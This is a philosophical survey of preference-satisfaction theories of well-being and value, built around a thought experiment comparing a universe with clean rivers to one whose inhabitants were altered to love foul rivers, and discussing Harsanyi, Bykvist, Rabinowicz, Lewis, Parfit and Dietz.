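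Greaves and Lederman call such methods *structuralist*, because they take the common measure from the structure of each person's ranking. In their example, the method counts places, so that one person's third-worst outcome is as good for her as another person's third-worst is for him. They also describe a *primitivist* approach, which treats the strength of a desire as a basic fact that can be compared between people. A primitivist can resist Hausman's argument by saying that a preference is more than its place in a ranking. People do say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does, but they may be comparing how much each child prefers having the scoop to going without. That would compare differences, not levels. Greaves and Lederman think that primitivism needs much more work but has as good a chance as structuralism.

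If Hausman is right that preference accounts lead to the zero-one rule, the rule strengthens the equal-goodness objection. Someone who alters the people of B* thoroughly enough can make them prefer their universe to every alternative, which gives them a score of 1. The people of A score 1 only if they have the best outcome they could want, and most people can think of some improvement. The rule would then rank B* above A.

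### Extended preferences

Harsanyi hoped to derive a common measure from preferences. A person may have preferences about her own life and also *extended preferences*, which are about being a particular person with that person's tastes. For example, she might prefer living in a village as Marta, with Marta's love of the sea, to living there as Ines, with Ines's ambitions. Her ranking then includes both women's lives, and her preferences among gambles over such lives would supply a unit.

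The idea can sound incoherent, since Marta cannot be Ines. Matthew Adler, who has used extended preferences in his work on distributing well-being fairly, interprets most of them as judgements about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that this abandons the purpose of extended preferences, which was to explain who is better off by what people prefer. Their solution draws on a case from the philosopher John Perry, who noticed sugar on a supermarket floor and knew that some shopper was spilling it before he realised that he was that shopper. He then learned something about his own place in the world. Preferences can also be about one's place in the world, so a preference for being Ines ranks pairs, each consisting of a universe and a person in it. Marta can have this preference while knowing that she is Marta, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that she will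 stay sick.

Even if extended preferences make sense, they provide a single measure only if everyone has the same ones, or if there is some acceptable way to combine them. Harsanyi believed that everyone's extended preferences are fundamentally the same. One person may prefer an adventurous life with a taste for adventure to a quiet life with a taste for quiet, and another may prefer the reverse. Harsanyi attributed this disagreement to differences in their genes and upbringing, which the descriptions of the two lives leave out. He thought that if the descriptions included these causes, both people would rank the lives in the same way.

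The philosopher John Broome objected in 1998 that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. In his example, which Greaves and Lederman retell, Olga values understanding more than money and would rather be an academic than a banker, while Neil would rather be a banker. If we add to the description of the banker's life a love of high earnings and the upbringing that produced it, Olga still doesn't want that life. Her own upbringing made her care little for money, or for loving money, and it continues to influence her when she considers the longer description. Similarly, in the rivers example, the people of A won't come to want B* if they are told exactly how its inhabitants learned to love foul water.

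Broome's objection seems decisive against Harsanyi's argument for agreement. Greaves and Lederman go on to ask whether extended preferences could provide a measure without it, supposing that someone found a reasonable way to combine people's differing rankings. Such a measure should meet two conditions. It should respect each person's preferences about her own life, or it isn't a preference account of well-being, and it should follow any extended preference that everybody shares. But the two conditions can conflict. Suppose that Olga and Neil would each rather live in universe W than in universe Z. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga in Z than Neil in W, and would rather be Neil in Z than Olga in W. Then:

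- Olga is better off in W than in Z, since she prefers W.
- Olga in Z is better off than Neil in W, since everyone would rather be her.
- Neil is better off in W than in Z, since he prefers W.
- Neil in Z is better off than Olga in W, since everyone would rather be him.

These judgements form a circle, with Olga in W both above and below Neil in Z. Yet each person's preferences are coherent.

The circle couldn't arise if everyone accepted Neil's ranking of the lives Neil might lead, and Olga's ranking of hers. But Olga may think so little of a banker's desires that she would want them frustrated if she had to have them. She would then rather be Neil as an academic than Neil as a banker, though Neil disagrees. Full information and clear reasoning don't seem to rule this out. The people of A could take the same view of B*. If they had to love foul rivers, they might still prefer the rivers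 to be clean.

A theorist could add that rational people adjust their preferences to the facts about who is better off, once they know them. Greaves and Lederman think this saves the conditions but has unacceptable consequences. If rational people still disagree about whether they would rather be Olga or Neil, neither can count as better off, and the same is true of almost every pair of lives belonging to different people. If even one person rationally regarded education as a curse, an educated life could not be better than an otherwise similar uneducated one. If rational people must instead agree completely, what Robert would ideally prefer depends on what Sarah would ideally prefer, even if he has no interest in Sarah. The account also becomes circular, like a theory on which 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, where being rational includes having correct beliefs about arithmetic.

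Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences are coherent but can't support the comparisons a preference theorist needs. They leave open whether preference accounts are true, since structuralism or primitivism may yet succeed.

### Caring about which preferences one has

People also care about which preferences they have, and Voorhoeve argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that this causes trouble for any measure of welfare by preference satisfaction. Someone committed to a friend wants to keep caring about that friend, and not only for the friend to do well while the caring lasts. Someone who didn't care which preferences she had would lack such commitments and would never try to shape her own values. Voorhoeve thinks this concern is important enough that a preference account has to include it, which means using extended preferences.

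Voorhoeve's example is a struggling artist who might become a successful banker and acquire a banker's tastes. Voorhoeve scores each outcome between 0 and 1 by the gamble method. To the artist, the best possible outcome is to succeed as an artist with an artist's tastes, and the worst is to struggle as an artist with a banker's tastes. The artist's present life scores 0.8, and life as a successful banker with a banker's tastes scores 0.3. After the change, he would score the banker's life 1.

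If we judge each life by the preferences he has while leading it, as the diagonal comparison does, his welfare rises from 0.8 to 1. But this ignores his wish to remain someone who loves art. If we always use the artist's preferences he has at the start, his welfare falls from 0.8 to 0.3, but then we judge the contented banker by values he has given up. Voorhoeve considers averaging the two sets of preferences according to how long he holds each. By this method, a man who had an artist's preferences for thirty years and then a banker's for ten would benefit from evening classes in art appreciation, even though he now sees no value in them.

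The rise from 0.8 to 1 relies on the zero-one rule, since it compares a score on the artist's scale with a score on the banker's. But Voorhoeve's complaint about ignoring the artist's wish doesn't depend on the numbers. It doesn't require that anyone manipulated the artist either, because Voorhoeve sets aside changes caused by coercion or by damage to a person's ability to think. He suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure and success in one's main projects. The list would also include whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have.

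The difficulty disappears when people's extended preferences stay the same. Voorhoeve describes a hedonist who wants a fish dinner for her birthday and later comes to prefer steak. She has always ranked combinations of outcomes and tastes by how much pleasure they bring her, so her welfare in each case is the pleasure she gets. If the people of A and B* were all hedonists like her, one could compare their universes by pleasure. The example of the rivers is hard because the people of A don't see their love of clean water as interchangeable with any other equally pleasant taste.

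### Choosing a universe without knowing whom one will be

*A system of infinite ethics*, posted to an online forum by a writer called Chantiel, rates whole universes on a common scale. If a universe already contains infinite good and bad, no act can change the totals, so a theory that adds up value can't rank one act above another. To avoid this problem, Chantiel imagines someone who will be born into a universe but doesn't know who she will be or what her circumstances and values will be, and rates the universe by her expected satisfaction with it. Only beings with preferences count, though they needn't be conscious, and each being's satisfaction lies between 0 and 1.

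Suppose someone who doesn't know which inhabitant she will be has an equal chance of wanting clean rivers and scoring 0.6, or wanting foul rivers and scoring 0.9. Her expected satisfaction is 0.75, but this average means something only if 0.6 for one kind of inhabitant is less satisfaction than 0.9 for the other. She can't use her own values to decide whether it is, because she doesn't know what they will be. Rawls would have called her a "bare person". So the calculation needs a scale that is already common to everyone.

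In the comments, Chantiel sets the scale using what is effectively the zero-one rule. A commenter grants that this makes individuals comparable, but asks whether it fails if someone can always imagine a worse outcome, for instance by adding another fifty years of torture. Chantiel had suggested that, with infinitely many outcomes, scores could approach 0 and 1 without reaching them. This keeps the scores within bounds, but doesn't show that two people near the top of their scales are equally well off.

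Chantiel's reasons for bounding satisfaction don't show this either. One is that without bounds, a single being capable of unlimited satisfaction, a "utility monster", could justify any amount of suffering by everyone else. Another is that expected values can be undefined if satisfaction has no limits. Both reasons support a bounded scale, but they apply equally to one that runs from 0 to 1 for Nils and from 0 to 10 for Clara. The commenter also objects that a lower bound makes further suffering count for almost nothing once a life is bad enough. Fifty more years of torture for someone already close to 0 could then matter less than a speck of dust in the eye of someone in the middle of the scale. Chantiel accepts this in principle for people whose torture would have lasted almost unimaginably long anyway.

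The proposal would also rate altered universes highly. If B*'s inhabitants want everything exactly as it is, a person born there can expect to score 1 whoever she turns out to be. Cleaning B's rivers would match that score only if it gave everyone in B the best outcome on their own scale.

### Incomparable universes

Suppose none of these methods works, and nobody can compare how strongly people with different preferences favour their universes. Then A and B* are incomparable in how good they are for their inhabitants, rather than equally good. If they were equally good, any improvement to A, such as a new footbridge that everyone there wanted, would make A better than B*. Since they are incomparable, the footbridge makes A better than it was, but A may still be neither better nor worse than B*.

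A preference theorist can therefore reject the tie and keep Bykvist's easy comparisons, in which B still ranks last. But critics wanted a reason to think A better for its people than B*, and incomparability doesn't give them one. If someone could either clean the rivers of B or alter its people, the theorist could say that both would help, but not that cleaning the rivers would help more. She would also lose comparisons she may want to keep. She couldn't say, for example, that a universe whose people adore their lives is better for its inhabitants than one whose people have different tastes and only mildly like theirs.

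If primitivists are right and we can compare the strengths of different people's desires, these comparisons become possible again. A and B* would then tie only if their inhabitants' desires happened to be equally strong. But whoever altered the people of B* could have made their desire stronger, and B* would then be better for its inhabitants than A is for its own.

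## Whether to judge a universe by its inhabitants' preferences or by ours

So far, we have judged B* by the preferences of its own inhabitants. A critic who thinks A is better may want to use other people's preferences instead. The people of A want clean rivers, as do most of us, and we would still disapprove of B* however much its altered inhabitants enjoyed it. The diagonal comparison gives our disapproval no weight. Bykvist defends this by arguing that other ways of choosing whose preferences count lead to contradictions or to results nobody should accept.

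### When every judge agrees

Bykvist shows that two seemingly compatible principles contradict each other. The first, *Dominance*, is that if a person would prefer one life to another whichever life she led, the preferred life is better for her. This seems right, and it should be the easiest case to judge because her preference doesn't depend on which life she leads. The second is his world-bound principle, on which a life is good for someone exactly when she favours it while leading it.

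Suppose Vera can stay single or marry, and that she would have the following attitudes. The numbers are Bykvist's, though the story isn't.

| If Vera is | attitude to single life | attitude to married life |
|---|---|---|
| single | 0 | −2 |
| married | 8 | 6 |

Vera will be indifferent to her life if she stays single and will favour it if she marries, so her life will be good for her only if she marries. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so single life isn't better for her. But she will prefer single life either way, by 0 to −2 if she is single and by 8 to 6 if she is married. By Dominance, single life is therefore better for her, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

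The contradiction arises even if nobody can compare the strength of Vera's feelings between the two rows. It requires only that she favours married life when married, doesn't favour single life when single, and ranks single life first in each row.

Bykvist gives up Dominance. He expects economists to give up the world-bound principle instead and consider only which life a person prefers. They could point out that Vera will regret her marriage, and argue that sparing her regret matters more than giving her a life she favours. He replies that the 6 already reflects any regret, because it is her attitude to married life as a whole.

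Dominance also causes trouble without the world-bound principle. Suppose someone could become a teacher, a sailor or a baker, and her ranking of the three lives would depend on which one she led:

| If she becomes a | first choice | second choice | third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | baker | teacher | sailor |
| sailor | teacher | sailor | baker |
| baker | sailor | baker | teacher |

She would rather be a teacher than a sailor, both as a teacher and as a sailor, so by Dominance the teacher's life is better for her than the sailor's. By the same reasoning, the sailor's life is better than the baker's, and the baker's is better than the teacher's. Each ranking is coherent, but together they form a circle. Philosophers dispute whether "better" can run in a circle. Even if it can, Bykvist says, a theory with this result would be a poor guide to action, because whichever life she chose,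 another would be better.

Dominance doesn't apply directly to A and B*, because the people of A prefer A and the people of B* prefer B*. A critic could try to show that A is better than B* by comparing both with B, where the rivers are foul and people want them clean. A is better than B, because the people of both universes want clean rivers. B and B* have the same rivers, so if people care only about the rivers, the inhabitants of each are indifferent between the two. Someone who goes only by comparative preferences should therefore call B and B* equally good. It follows that A is better than B*.

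But the same steps lead to the opposite conclusion. Let C be a universe with clean rivers whose people want them foul. B* is better than C, because the people of both want foul rivers and only B* has them. C and A have the same rivers, so the inhabitants of each are indifferent between them, and the two universes count as equally good. So B* is better than A. The argument fails in both directions because it treats people who hate their rivers as no worse off than people who love the same rivers, which Bykvist rejects as absurd.

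### Relative verdicts and actual preferences

A common way to escape a contradiction is to relativise the conflicting claims. Neither life is good for Vera relative to the attitudes she would have if single, but both are good relative to those she would have if married. Single life is better relative to either set of attitudes, and all these judgements are consistent. Similarly, A is good and B* is bad relative to the people of A, and the reverse is true relative to the people of B*.

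Bykvist regards this as a last resort, because we wanted to know which life is good for Vera, not just which life matches a given set of attitudes. The relative verdicts about rivers are also odd. The people of B hate their foul rivers, but relative to the attitudes held in B*, they are already doing as well as anyone could wish.

*Actualism* is the view that we should judge universes only by the preferences that people have in the actual universe. On one version, "actual" refers to the speaker's universe, just as "here" refers to the speaker's location. If A comes about, the preferences of its people are the actual ones and A is better than B*, but if B* comes about, B* is better than A.

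Bykvist objects that a life could then be better for someone even though he would be no better off leading it. Suppose a single man prefers being married, but would prefer being single if he married. This theory implies that married life is better for him while he is single, but would no longer be better if he married.

He also objects that the theory is useless to anyone who is trying to decide. Someone who can either clean B's rivers or alter its people wants to know which would be better before she chooses. According to the theory, A is better if she cleans the rivers, and B* is better if she alters the people. She would have to predict what she will do to find out which act is right, and once she was certain of that, she would have nothing left to decide. A defender could say that an act is right if its outcome would be the best one once she had performed it. But both of her acts pass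 this test, and neither of the single man's options does.

On another version, which Bykvist calls *rigidified* actualism, "actual" always refers to our own universe, even when we discuss others. Most of us want clean rivers, so A is better than B* whatever anybody does. This gives critics a stable verdict in favour of A, but it ignores preferences that people have only in other universes. For instance, we sometimes compare the lives that a child who was never conceived might have had. She has no actual preferences, and although other people may have preferences about her life, what would have been good for her should depend on her own.

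Rigidified actualism has a similar problem with people who do exist. It makes how well someone's life goes in another universe depend on her preferences in the actual one, however different her character would have been. The philosopher Eden Lin pointed out in 2019 that a person could then count as well off in a universe where all the desires she had there were frustrated. C comes close to being an example. Its people hate their clean rivers, but if the same people want clean rivers in the actual universe, the theory implies that the rivers are good for them in C too. This seems to refute rigidified actualism as an account of what is good for someone. People liked the preference view because it didn't count things as good for a person who was indifferent to them, but this version counts something as good for her even when she detests it.

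### The case for the diagonal

A theorist could avoid choosing a single set of judges by counting everybody's attitudes, adding up each column of Bykvist's grid. In the river example, A gets 8 + 8 − 6 = 10, while B and B* each get −6 − 6 + 8 = −4. A scores highest, but only because two of the three universes on the list have people who want clean rivers. If we add C to the list, A and B* tie at 4, although neither universe has changed.

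In a similar case from Bykvist, a woman would love the second of two lives and feel nothing for the first, whichever of them she led. He can't see why the attitudes she would have in some third life should affect which of the two is better for her, if she would be no wiser in that life than in the others. Adding up columns also makes B and B* equal, even though one population is wretched and the other delighted.

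Another proposal also counts how a person feels about the lives she isn't leading. Suppose someone rates her own life 10 and another life 20. She may regret missing the other life, so a theorist could subtract the difference and leave her with 0. Bykvist replies that imaginary alternatives could then turn a good life into a bad one. If she rated her own life 20 and some blissful life 100, her score would fall to −60, even if nobody could ever lead the blissful one. Any regret she actually feels is already counted, as in Vera's case, and he argues that if she feels none, missing something good doesn't harm her.

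This proposal wouldn't help critics of B* anyway. The people of A can probably think of a universe they would like better than their own, but whoever altered the people of B* could have made sure that they want no other.

The diagonal comparison avoids the contradiction by keeping the world-bound principle and dropping Dominance. Its result doesn't depend on which universe is actual, so someone making a choice can use it.

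The drawback of this view is that it implies married life is better for Vera, by 6 to 0, although she would rather be single whichever life she led. It would be hard to tell her that before the wedding. Still, single Vera would be indifferent to her life and married Vera would be glad of hers, so it would be stranger to say that single Vera was better off. If the question is how well a life goes for the person who leads it, the drawback seems acceptable.

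When critics of B* rank A above it, they may mean that clean rivers are better than foul ones, regardless of who is better off. Some preference theorists can agree, depending on what they think preferences give value to.

### Getting what one wants, and the thing one wants

Preference utilitarians base value on preferences, but Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, distinguish two ways of doing so. Suppose we want a rainforest to survive for its own sake, and not for its timber. On the *satisfaction reading*, the valuable thing is that our preference is satisfied. On the *object reading*, it is the forest's survival, because that is what we prefer. As long as we have this preference, it is satisfied if and only if the forest survives. But in a universe where nobody cares about forests, a forest's survival would satisfy no inhabitant's preference, so it would be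 valuable in itself only on the object reading.

The two philosophers connect these readings with two pictures of an impartial person. A *spectator* stands back from everyone's concerns and, out of benevolence, wants people to get whatever they want. A *participant* imagines herself in other people's places and adopts their preferences, so she comes to want the forest to survive because of what the forest is like.

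Österberg defends the satisfaction reading. Rabinowicz argues for the object reading in *Värde grundat på preferens* (1996), a shorter Swedish version of the joint paper. Someone who wants to understand relativity theory out of curiosity is interested in the theory, and she may not care that understanding it will also satisfy one of her desires. Rabinowicz also adapts an argument from the eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler. If all we wanted was to have our preferences satisfied, we would have no preferences to satisfy. So the satisfaction reading requires people to care about things like forests and physics, but denies that these things have any value of their own. He finds it hard to see why getting what we want should be valuable if none of the things we want are valuable themselves.

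His argument about imaginary cases bears most directly on A and B*. Critics of preference utilitarianism often ask what would follow if nobody cared about nature. On the satisfaction reading, the survival of rainforests would then have no value. On Rabinowicz's version of the object reading, its value depends on what actual people want for that case. If we want rainforests to survive even where nobody cares about them, their survival there would be valuable.

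The same reasoning applies to rivers. Suppose we want rivers to be clean even in a universe whose people have come to like them dirty. Clean rivers would then be valuable in that universe too. A has clean rivers and B* doesn't, so A ranks above B*, other things being equal.

This ranking depends on exactly what we want. Many of our preferences about other people depend on theirs. For example, we want a guest to have coffee only if she likes it. If we want clean rivers only for people who want them clean, the foul rivers of B* don't count against it. Rabinowicz allows for this, because on his view the preferences of imaginary people matter when ours depend on them.

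We presumably also want people not to be miserable, so C would rank below A because the people in C hate their clean rivers. Unlike a rigidified actualist about well-being, someone who accepts the object reading can value C's clean rivers without claiming that the rivers are good for the people there.

Rabinowicz gives two reasons for counting only actual preferences. A participant who adopted the preferences of every imaginable person would have too many conflicting ones, and they might cancel out. If she instead judged each imaginary universe by the preferences people have in it, the survival of the forest would be intrinsically valuable in some universes and not in others. He thinks this contradicts the idea of intrinsic value, since something with intrinsic value has it in every possible situation.

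He uses a comparison, which he credits to Bykvist, to explain how actual preferences could fix values for all universes. We fix the length of a metre by some standard, such as a bar in Paris. If the bar had been longer, people would have said that an umbrella one metre long was shorter than a metre, but the umbrella would have been as long as it is now. Similarly, our preferences fix what is valuable, and it remains valuable in universes where people prefer other things.

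When critics ask why actual preferences deserve this privilege, Rabinowicz admits that he may have no further justification. He compares this privilege to our concern for what actually happens, since we don't grieve over the horrors of merely possible universes.

That reply is less helpful when someone is about to change people's preferences. If she does, the new preferences will be as actual as the old ones were, and the people who hold them may outnumber those who still want clean rivers. Counting only actual preferences would rank A above B* while B* is imaginary, but might not once someone had brought B* about.

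### Whether the object reading is still about welfare

Several commentators thought that the object reading no longer addressed what utilitarians care about, which is how well people fare. Van Roojen (1996) interprets the reading as saying that preferences matter because people are the best judges of what is valuable. Depending on what we want, the theory could then recommend acts that no utilitarian would accept. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) consider the extreme case, in which we prefer a universe with no sentient beings. On the object reading, that universe would be valuable even though it contained nobody to benefit.

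Torbjörn Tännsjö makes a related objection that the object reading is really an objective list of valuable things, plus a theory that derives the list from our preferences. Rabinowicz replies that no sharp line separates theories about which things are valuable from theories about the nature of value. McNaughton and Garrard think the role of preferences matters more than where one draws that line. On the satisfaction reading, what matters in every universe is that its inhabitants' preferences are satisfied. On the object reading, our preferences determine what is valuable, but satisfying them is not itself valuable.

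Brännmark (1998), in *Deltagarmodellen för preferensutilitarism*, suspects that utilitarians will find the participant's outlook too unlike utilitarianism, and that everyone else will find it too similar. He still thinks it has advantages. Someone who wants to save the rainforest cares about the forest, and a participant shares that concern, whereas a spectator treats the content of people's preferences as irrelevant.

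A spectator has no reason to choose between A and B* if the people in both are equally satisfied. But a participant who imagined herself in the place of B*'s people would come to want foul rivers, as they do. Rabinowicz gets a different answer only because he doesn't let her adopt the preferences of people who aren't actual.

Van Roojen also argues against that restriction. Suppose we count only the preferences people would have with full information, good reasoning and suitable emotional responses. If everyone in that position, actual or merely possible, would agree, we don't need the restriction. If they would disagree, we have no grounds for thinking that actual people are right, and he says we should then be relativists rather than actualists.

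He also describes an object reading without the restriction. On this reading, the things a person desires make up her good, so a benevolent person thinking about B* would want its people to have the rivers they want. A and B* then rank equally again.

In *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, Van Weelden (2018) applies the two readings to what is good for a person. He prefers the object reading because it better fits the subjectivist idea that a person's good depends on her own attitudes. On the satisfaction reading, every satisfied desire is good for her whether or not she wants to have satisfied desires. But he grants that the two readings may always agree on how well off anyone is.

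If so, the object reading alone doesn't imply that the people of A are better off than those of B*. A ranks higher in Rabinowicz's argument because he counts only actual preferences.

Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, doubts that anyone can defend both the claim that preferences are the source of value and the claim that values would stay the same if preferences changed. The philosopher Sven Danielsson put this worry more bluntly, saying that if one thing depends on another, changing the second should make some difference to the first. Rønnow-Rasmussen also asks how utilitarians could add up the values of things as different as forests and knowledge.

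Rabinowicz partly concedes the point. If we suppose that a different universe is the actual one, different things count as valuable in all universes. So value does depend on preferences, but only in the sense that it is relative to a perspective. This brings back the relative verdicts that Bykvist regarded as a last resort.

### Whether cruelty would have been good if we had valued it

The same problem is worse for subjectivists about value in general. If things are good because we value them, it seems cruelty would have been good if we had valued it.

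The American philosopher David Lewis held a theory of this kind. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (2009) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. The paper comes from a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), in which Michael Smith explains the appeal of such theories. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, yet they also seem to motivate the people who make them, and motivation requires desire. If believing that something is valuable means believing that we would want it under suitable conditions, it is easier to see why such beliefs are connected with desires.

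A theorist like Lewis can answer the charge about cruelty by saying that "good" refers to what we are actually disposed to value, even when we use it to describe universes whose people value other things. If we had valued cruelty, we would have called it good, but it would still have been bad.

McNaughton and Garrard compare this move with a theory of colour on which actual human responses determine what counts as green. On that theory, grass would still be green even if everyone saw it as red. They point out that people who hold this theory usually think colours are real. So, contrary to what Rabinowicz assumes, tying a word to our actual responses needn't mean that we project values onto the world.

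Tying the word "value" to our actual dispositions didn't reassure Lewis. In his example, we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. Someone troubled by that possibility won't be comforted to learn that the word "value" still wouldn't have applied to seasickness and sleaze. He thought that tying the word to our actual dispositions made the worry harder to express but didn't remove it.

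Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argued similarly in a series of blog posts in 2008 that "right" refers to a fixed standard, not to whatever we happen to want at the time. If a pill made us want to kill people, killing would still be wrong. In one post, he imagined a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps whose sizes are prime numbers. On his account, the pebble-sorters don't disagree with us about what is right, because they are following a different standard.

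The people of B* could likewise tie "good" to their own dispositions and say that foul rivers would have been good even if nobody had altered their values. They have as much right to do this with their word as we have with ours. Both groups would then speak truly, even though we call clean rivers better and they call foul rivers better. Objecting that someone tampered with their values doesn't help, since people who had always loved foul rivers could use the word in the same way.

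If the people of A and B* had to share a river, they would disagree about whether to clean it, even after they had learned exactly what each side meant by "good". The comparison with the metre makes their different meanings look harmless because it leaves out this kind of disagreement. If another country used a longer bar as its standard, its people wouldn't disagree with us about the umbrella's length, and we could convert their measurements into ours.

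Lewis asks who "we" are in his definition. The answer matters because we may not all respond to things in the same way, as Egan (2012) notes in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*. If "we" includes the people of both A and B*, neither clean rivers nor foul ones are a value, because neither is something both groups would value. If "we" includes only people who share the speaker's dispositions, each group has values of its own.

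Tying the word "good" to our actual attitudes answers the charge about cruelty as critics usually phrase it, because cruelty, as we use the word, would not have been good even if we had approved of it. We also do not have to abandon our values because other people could have had different ones. Someone deciding whether to clean the rivers of B or alter its people has to judge by her own values, and if she cares about clean rivers for their own sake, she has a reason to clean them. But the people of B* could use the same reasoning to keep their rivers foul, and neither group can show in this way that it is better off.

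## Whether creating a satisfied preference does any good

Altering the people of B so that they want foul rivers gives them a satisfied preference, but it also takes away their preference for clean ones. Suppose instead that the stones in the riverbed are grey, nobody in B has ever thought about them, and someone makes everybody want them to be grey. Each person then has one more satisfied preference and has lost none. If that makes them better off, anyone who can change what people want can improve their lives as often as she likes without changing anything else in the universe.

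In 1989 the political philosopher Brian Barry argued that it can be good for people to get what they actually want without it being good for them to have as many satisfied wants as possible. He was replying to John Rawls, who had complained that if satisfaction is what matters, people must be ready to drop their aims and loyalties whenever new ones promise more of it. Barry adapted a slogan about population, which says that we should make people happy but needn't make happy people. In his version, we favour "making desires satisfied" and are neutral about "making satisfied desires".

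In *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, Dietz (2023) names the two positions. On the *proactive view*, acquiring a new satisfied desire directly benefits a person. On the *reactive view*, only the satisfaction of desires she already has can do so. Both views allow that a new desire can benefit her indirectly, as when a taste for running improves her health.

Any theory that adds up a person's satisfactions and subtracts her frustrations is proactive, because the sum doesn't depend on where her desires came from. The diagonal comparison is proactive too. On that comparison, Bykvist's philosopher gains by moving from Oxford to Sweden, because he would love a fiddler's life once he was leading it, even though he is slightly averse to it while in Oxford.

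The equal-goodness objection relies on this feature. If an implanted love of foul rivers counts in full, the people of B* can be as well off as the people of A, or even better off. On the totalist theory, someone with a hundred satisfied preferences is better off than someone with ten, other things being equal, so whoever altered the people of B could make them better off than the people of A by giving them more preferences that their world satisfies. *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being* (Barrett 2021) defends the totalist theory against critics who think no desire theory gives plausible results when people gain or lose desires.

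A reactive theorist can reply that giving people a wish for foul rivers does them no good, even if the rivers then fully satisfy it. It is less clear what she should say about a universe whose people have always loved their foul rivers. Nobody altered these people, but each of them acquired that love at some time, just as each person in A acquired a love of clean rivers. If acquiring a satisfied desire never makes anyone better off, neither population gains anything from getting the rivers it loves, and the two universes tie again. To avoid this, the reactive theorist has to explain which desires count as already there when she compares whole universes.

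### The drug and the red tree

Parfit addresses someone who believes that the sum of her satisfied desires determines how well her life goes, and offers to improve her life by injecting her with a drug. From then on, she will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the dose will be pleasant or painful, though the desire will become very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. She will always have ample supplies of the drug, and will otherwise spend her days as she does now.

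She would rather not be an addict, and she will always regret becoming one. But this preference is weaker than the cravings she has every morning. If each satisfied craving counts for 5 and a lifetime of regret counts for 1,000, the satisfied cravings outweigh the regret after 201 mornings. The summing theory therefore implies that the injection has made her life better, which Parfit finds implausible.

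He considers ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have. This would exclude the cravings, but also the desire of someone in great pain to be rid of it, since she would prefer not to have that desire either. On this view, her pain couldn't be bad for her. This gives him another reason to go by preferences about whole lives, or about parts of them considered as wholes. The addict prefers a life without addiction both before and after the injection, and that preference already takes the cravings into account.

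This solution works because the drug doesn't change her preferences about her life. A more thorough drug could also make her delighted to be an addict. Parfit considers a different conflict, in which he must choose between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He would be mildly glad of the party if he went and very glad of the play if he stayed in, so he concludes that the play would give him a better evening. By the same reasoning, a delighted addict seems better off than she would have been as a mildly contented non-addict. The people of B* are in her position, because someone has made them glad of the lives they lead.

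Dietz also cites a case from Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). Someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, then gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. Her wish is satisfied, but it is hard to believe anyone has done her a favour.

Kate's case tests the proactive view better than the drug case does, because she has no regrets and faces no threat of pain. Heathwood, in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that the difference matters to well-being. If only genuine attraction counts, a proactive theorist can reply that the addict merely seeks her dose. That reply wouldn't work for Kate if the pill made her genuinely attracted to the idea of a red tree, or for the people of B* if they were genuinely attracted to foul rivers.

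Dietz connects such cases with the different ways in which beliefs and desires are supposed to fit the world. A belief should match the facts, whereas someone with a desire wants the facts to match it. If I wrongly believe that my neighbour's door is green, I could make my belief true by painting the door, but that would be a strange way to pursue the truth. Making someone want what is already there may look like the same kind of cheating. Connie Rosati made a related point in 1996, arguing that what is good for a person must suit her. If a surgeon makes someone care about something she would never otherwise have cared about, we would say that he has made her fit the thing.

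He also thinks the proactive view is less subjective than it looks. A hedonist holds that pleasure is good for Kate whether or not she cares about it. On a natural reading, a proactive theorist treats satisfied desires the same way, as good for Kate to acquire even if she never wanted more of them. That is awkward for anyone who accepted the preference view because it left Kate's good up to her.

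### New hobbies and early deaths

Other cases favour the proactive view. Heathwood points out that we seem to benefit a friend when we introduce her to a dish or a hobby that she comes to love. Suppose we introduce her to birdwatching, which she had never thought about, and a few years later she goes every weekend. She now has many satisfied desires she would otherwise have lacked, and it would be odd to deny that they make her life better.

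A reactive theorist can reply that birdwatching benefited the friend by satisfying an older, more general desire for interesting ways to spend her time. The friend also enjoys birdwatching, whereas Kate may feel nothing when she thinks of the red tree. If the pill filled Kate with joy whenever she thought of the tree, giving it to her would seem much more like a favour. So the birdwatching example may be persuasive because the friend enjoys her hobby, and a reactive theorist can count that pleasure as a benefit if she already wanted to enjoy her weekends.

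This reply doesn't help with people who have hardly any desires. Dietz suggests that the life of a person who cares about almost nothing is seriously lacking. Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, argues that nobody should enter a machine like Zinke's, which makes people want whatever is actually the case. But Forrester also thinks someone with no desires would be better off with some. On the reactive view, giving such a person new desires can't benefit her, because she has no existing ones to satisfy.

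Early death is an even harder case for the reactive view. We usually explain why death is bad for someone by pointing to the good things she would have had if she had lived. Suppose a carefree girl of sixteen dies before forming any serious wishes about adult life. If she had lived, she would have become a midwife, loved her work and raised a family. A proactive theorist can say that she lost all the satisfactions this life would have brought. On the reactive view, she lost only what a longer life would have done for the desires she had at sixteen. Dietz gives the further examples of a newborn, and of someone so heartbroken that she no longer has significant desires about her future. The reactive view implies that either would lose little by dying, which is hard to believe.

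The reactive theorist must also account for new desires that go unsatisfied. Suppose the pill makes Kate long for the tree to be blue, but the tree stays red. The pill has plausibly harmed her, which is some reason to think that creating a satisfied desire would benefit her. Dietz compares this to a dispute in population ethics, where many people believe that we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. This difference has proved hard to justify.

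### A desire for a book

Dietz adds two principles that he thinks even a reactive theorist should accept. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem that would otherwise mean nothing to her. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, getting the book seems to benefit her now that she wants it, and a friend would have a reason to buy it for her. Dietz calls the general principle, that once someone has acquired a desire for something, that thing benefits her, *Post-Acquisition Benefit*.

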